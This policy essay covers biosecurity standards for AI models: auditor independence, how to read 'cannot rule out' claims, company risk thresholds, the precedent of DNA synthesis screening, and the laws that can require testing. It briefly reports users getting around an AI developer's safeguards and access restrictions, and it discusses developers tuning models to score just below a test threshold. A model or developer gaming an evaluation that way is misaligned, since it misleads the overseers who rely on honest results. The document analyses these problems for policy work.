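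### Separating roles and paying auditors

Separating the roles is the easiest remedy. A standard could bar the people who write the test items from giving the final judgement on the results, and bar the developer from choosing the reviewer. Complete separation is unrealistic with so few specialists, so a workable rule might let SecureBio, for example, both write and run a test, but require biologists from elsewhere to review the conclusions.

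Those reviewers would need the full records. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how people evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can appear to complete a task correctly despite making a huge mistake along the way, and that nobody will notice the mistake without looking at every step. In biology, the records could also show that an agent that failed at the last step had completed all the difficult ones.

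Disclosing funding is easy, but it only warns readers about a bias and doesn't tell them how large it is. Evaluators also depend on developers for more than money. AP points out that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. A report should therefore state who chose the evaluator, what access the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and whether the developer could edit the report or block its publication.

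The most ambitious remedy, proposed by the Belfer Center, is a market of private auditors. Government would define the safety outcomes and license technical auditors to enforce safeguards on leading models, with technical standards from NIST or CAISSI supporting the audits. The certified evaluators that Johns Hopkins suggests would run tests but not enforce anything. Private auditors could hire faster and pay more than a government agency, and CAISSI could spend its small budget on methods and difficult cases.

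In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies voluntarily agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But a model can work as intended and still help someone make a weapon, so an audit could satisfy the accord without including any biology tests.

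Licensing would show that an auditor is competent but wouldn't make it independent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and could switch to a more generous agency. AI auditors would have far fewer customers. An auditor paid equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Auditors would also compete for the few biologists who now work for developers and non-profits, and most auditors would lack the clearances to see the threat information some tests depend on.

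It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the licensing body to assign each model an auditor, and change the auditor every few years. Auditors would use test items supplied by CAISSI and wouldn't need to know the intelligence behind them. CAISSI could repeat a small random sample of the audits, perhaps one in ten, and suspend the licence of any auditor whose results it repeatedly failed to reproduce.

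## What should follow from a test result, and who can require it?

An auditor can confirm a test result, but someone still has to decide what the developer must do about it, preferably before the result arrives. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, gives an example from pandemic planning. In 2023, he learned from the Situation Room that H5N1 flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed nothing unusual.

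Panjabi thinks AI policy lacks the discipline of deciding in advance what should happen when AI crosses a threshold. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold for biological attacks that year. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but says nothing happened in response because nobody had planned a response beforehand.

### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a danger

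One clean success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes. Repeated failures only limit how high its success rate could plausibly be, and never prove that it is zero. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. It takes about 300 straight failures to bring the limit below 1%, and the limit applies only to the prompts and tools the evaluator tried.

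Developers used to rule out danger with easy tests such as WMDP, because a model that failed them was unlikely to be dangerous. Leading models now pass most of these tests, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. When developers say they "cannot rule out" a danger, they mostly mean that the evidence is inconclusive.

Anthropic acted on this reasoning in May 2025, when it tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It said it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and similar weapons, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI likewise applied its "High" rating in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

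This is sensible when precautions do little harm. If extra safeguards would only inconvenience some biologists, even a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to add them. But the phrase has problems as a basis for a standard. It covers both a 2% doubt and a 60% doubt, so under a standard, developers should have to estimate the probability and explain their estimate. The label also tends to become permanent. Once models score near the maximum on the easy tests, every later model will get the same label unless someone builds a better test, and the label will no longer distinguish between models.

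Developers can be selective about how much evidence they require. A company may add a filter because its tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, but then demand firm proof before it accepts a result that would stop a release.

### The companies' levels

The OpenAI framework in force in July 2025 set two levels for biology and chemistry. A model was "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It was "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. (Congressional Research Service notes that OpenAI published a new governance framework in May 2026, so the wording may have changed.)

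Anthropic's levels look similar. CB-1 broadly concerns helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. In its September 2026 report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. Both companies therefore separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, unlike G42, which combined them in one threshold.

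However, companies can use similar wording but different baselines. OpenAI defined "meaningful help" relative to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Beam's developers compared their model with Kimi K3, a rival that anyone could already download. Both comparisons are reasonable, but if every company compares its new model with the latest rival, each can conclude that it has added almost nothing, even as the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. A standard should fix a baseline year for thresholds and let developers report comparisons with rivals separately.

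One company's judgements are also hard to compare over time. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help some state weapons programmes. Seven months later, it judged that a newer model had not reached CB-2. The statements may be consistent, since a model could help a state programme without helping it to create something new. But readers can't check that unless Anthropic explains how the two thresholds relate.

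### One trial, five decisions

The choice of threshold can matter more than the result. In Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial, novices with language models completed the core tasks about 0.8 times as often as those without. The data were consistent with a ratio from 0.24 to 2.62, and with a completion rate from about 2% to 13% for novices with models. Suppose five governments each had a different rule for when a developer must add safeguards, and this trial was their only evidence.

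| The developer must add safeguards... | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| if the trial shows that models at least double novices' success | No | The whole range would have to be above 2 |
| if the best estimate is at least a doubling | No | The best estimate is 0.8 |
| unless the trial rules out a doubling | Yes | The range extends to 2.62 |
| unless the trial rules out a tripling | No | The range stops below 3 |
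| unless the trial rules out that 10% of novices would succeed with a model | Yes | The rate could be as high as 13% |

The rules differ in how large an effect matters, whether they count relative or absolute success, and who bears the burden of proof. The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. Under the first rule, a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to run a small trial, because a small trial will rarely prove anything. Under the third rule, the same developer has a reason to run a large one, because only a large trial can rule out a doubling. For a severe danger, a standard should therefore require the developer to show that the effect is small.

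### Matching the response to the result

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "enabling capability thresholds" for model abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) says that members' frameworks list general safeguards but don't specify which ones suit biological risks. The taxonomy describes possible safeguards without recommending a combination, because researchers are still working out how well each safeguard withstands attack.

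The right safeguard depends on what the test found. If a hosted model helps novices, the developer can train it to refuse, filter requests and answers, and watch for accounts that keep probing the same subject. If the model helps experts, those measures will block many legitimate scientists who ask similar questions. It makes more sense to check users' identities and give verified researchers more access, though the Forum still classed this as experimental in July 2025.

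A developer that can't rule out a danger could release the model in stages, starting with a small, closely monitored group of users. This limits the damage if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, and gives the developer time to run better tests.

Publishing the weights removes most of these options. Users can remove the safeguards, and the Forum warns that they may also be able to recover knowledge the developer had erased, with modest effort. If a test shows a serious capability in a model intended for open release, the only dependable response is to keep the weights private.

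Developers also get evidence after release. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts, according to Panjabi. One user was studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. The Congressional Research Service adds that the users had got around safeguards, including regional access restrictions, but that Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not claim they intended harm. Such cases show which safeguards fail in practice, though they can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A standard should require developers to review their safeguards after such cases as well as after new test results.

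Panjabi suggests three triggers of his own:

- someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement
- an AI-generated sequence of concern turns up in an order to a DNA supplier or in an automated laboratory
- there is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

These are better triggers than a benchmark score because they are closer to harm. But he doesn't fully follow his own advice. He pairs the first with independent red-teaming before release and the second with tools for tracing AI-designed sequences. Both only help detect that a trigger has occurred, which leaves open what a developer or an official should do next.

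### Twenty years of DNA screening

Nobody in the United States can yet require AI developers to follow a shared rule of this kind. When the Johns Hopkins center proposed biosecurity standards for AI in 2025, it used the screening of synthetic DNA as its main precedent. Companies that make DNA to order check what customers order and who they are. This screening took more than 20 years to go from a voluntary practice to a requirement with outside testing.

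*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts in 2002, when scientists at Stony Brook made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A few suppliers began to screen orders. In 2006, a reporter from *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and received it at a house in London. That December, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and said federal research money should go only to those who bought from compliant suppliers.

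The industry agreed on a protocol first, after what *Nature* called a "standards war". In 2009, two of the largest suppliers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a fixed list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the plan within months after criticism. In November, both joined three other firms to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required an expert to review any order that might come from a pathogen or toxin. The industry avoided competing to offer the cheapest screening without any legal requirement to do so. But it knew that government guidance was coming, and Epstein and colleagues say it acted partly to ensure that any government rules would be well reasoned.

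The government published its voluntary guidance in 2010, and by 2015 compliance was widespread. But smaller suppliers remained inconsistent, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Gammack, who writes from inside the industry, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a supplier that skips it may win the order.

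Next, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy DNA from suppliers that screen, as a condition of their funding. By November of that year, the Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) had turned this condition into a contract clause. The condition has a lot of force in this market because about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, according to estimates cited in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

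The framework was to come in two stages. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that suppliers would first check stretches of 200 nucleotides (DNA's letters) against lists of regulated agents. From October 2026, they would check stretches of 50 and also look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they don't come from a listed agent. But in May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement was 15 months late. Eleven days before the second stage was due, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on judging sequences by function still hadn't appeared.

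### The policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

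NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and the algorithm that define a sequence of concern, and red-team the software and the suppliers. Previously, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

NIST has a head start on the tests. In EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists reported that NIST already had an effective data set for testing screening software, with pass and fail marks that industry generally supported. Mehta and Hopkins argue that this is the right order, because a mandate without a reliable way to check the tools becomes a compliance exercise with little effect on security. (Hopkins also co-wrote the 2025 proposal on AI, so this is the same argument applied to another field, not independent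 support for it.)

The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration can change it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several scientists' criticisms from a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

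Congress could close the gap for private buyers by making screening mandatory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June urging this, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have a good case, but the rule is easy for AI companies to support because it would bind DNA suppliers and not them.

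### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison is strongest for models that developers run on their own servers. Like a DNA supplier, the developer can refuse a request, check who is asking and improve its screening before the next request. Both industries also gain from clear guidance. Hopkins and colleagues say that government advice on what to screen for helped DNA suppliers narrow their biosecurity work, and that following it can reduce their potential liability. AI developers have asked for the same kind of guidance.

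But the tests in the two fields measure different things. NIST will check whether screening software flags the right orders. The closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard test such as BioTIER, which checks whether a model refuses the right prompts. DNA screening is therefore a good precedent for a standard on safeguards, but a weaker one for the standard on capabilities that Hopkins and colleagues put first.

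A DNA order is also a finished object that software can compare with a list. There is no comparable list of everything a general-purpose model can do, and a new prompt or tool may reveal something that nobody tested. DNA screening now has a similar problem. The Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) said that screening should in time cover all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, because lists of regulated organisms miss some of them. AI design tools make the lists even less reliable because they can produce a sequence that works like a dangerous one without resembling it. The people writing AI standards may therefore learn more from the difficult move to judging DNA by its function than from the years of checking it against lists.

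Once an open-weight model is released, no one controls who uses it. The closest parallel in biology is the benchtop DNA synthesizer, which lets customers make DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it from a supplier. The new policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. That could work for a machine with locked software, but a person who has downloaded a model's weights can remove such a check. The policy also encourages manufacturers to buy back older synthesizers, though it doesn't require them to, but model developers have no way to take back weights that people have already downloaded.

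The comparison with DNA suppliers also fails on secrecy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% to catch sequences of concern in realistic tests. Sentinel Bio also wants public information to stay vague enough that a bad actor can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. Keeping each AI model's refusal rate secret would protect much less, because anyone can try ten chatbots in an afternoon, whereas a rejected DNA order may lead to a call to the FBI. Publishing the rates puts pressure on the worst performers, which is probably worth more than that protection.

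Finally, the government has less leverage as a customer over AI developers than over suppliers of synthetic DNA. A condition on federal funding reaches most of the American market for synthetic DNA, but most of the people and businesses that pay for chatbots don't receive federal grants.

### Should the standard set the limits?

A shared limit would protect careful developers from careless competitors. Without one, each developer can choose a threshold that its model doesn't cross, and even a careful company may loosen its rules if a rival gains an advantage by having none. In its 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gammack describes the same pressure among DNA suppliers, which a voluntary protocol didn't remove.

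The case against a fixed limit is that it can outlast the measure it relies on. In its 2009 draft DNA guidance, the US government proposed screening only orders of at least 200 base pairs. Scientists objected, and the government agreed that the number was arbitrary. The final guidance dropped the minimum order length but still required suppliers to detect only sequences of 200 base pairs or more. The 2024 framework kept that number in its first stage. A number that lasted so long would be useless in AI, where the best published score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 34% to 54% in less than two years. The new DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, which would be too slow for an AI threshold.

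A fixed score would also tempt developers to train their models to score just below it, or to choose test conditions that produce such a score. No technical committee can work out from the data how many deaths would justify delaying a useful medical tool. Such a committee would have to include AI developers, because they have much of the expertise. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large DNA suppliers could benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, and large AI developers might try to set the limit to suit their own products.

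A standard can avoid most of this by defining the levels without deciding what a developer must do at each one. It would describe, for example, what counts as meaningful help to a novice, which baseline to use, and how much evidence a developer needs to claim that its model is below that level. A government would decide what each level requires of developers and answer to voters for it. The November policy on DNA divides the work in a similar way. The White House decided who must buy from certified suppliers and what happens if they don't, while NIST writes the technical standards and runs the tests.

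The link between a capability level and a test score should expire, perhaps after a year, unless someone shows that the score still means what it did. The description of the level, such as "helps a novice make a known pathogen", could stay the same for much longer, because that ability will still be worrying when nobody uses today's benchmarks.

### Who can require a test now?

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is 100 times the level at which the Johns Hopkins center suggested looking at a biological AI model, so nearly all biological models fall outside the duty.

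A voluntary European Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories must always assess the risk that a model will help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must define measurable risk thresholds, say which levels of risk they would accept and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so they can differ between signatories.

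Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws on the most advanced models. California's took effect first, in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe any biology test. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

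This lets the state enforce a company's promises, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, the company writes those promises itself, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. A recognised biology standard would strengthen both laws without new legislation, because regulators and journalists could ask why a developer's framework departed from it.

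The federal government has no comparable law. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has not enacted broad powers to regulate AI, either in general or in biology. The government's AI testing centre can test some models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments should require leading developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a public agency.

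Federal purchasing is the most obvious route that nobody is known to have used. Agencies could refuse to buy a general-purpose model unless its developer had reported a standard set of biology results, much as grant recipients must now buy DNA from certified suppliers. The condition would apply to any company that wanted government business, and it wouldn't need an act of Congress. But it would miss developers that release their weights for free and don't sell to the government. It would also be as easy to undo as the DNA framework, which one president introduced and the next ordered officials to replace.

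The White House accord with AI companies is weaker still. It is voluntary, although it mentions biosecurity and calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on. A signatory could find that its model helps novices, decide that the help isn't serious and release the model without breaking the accord.
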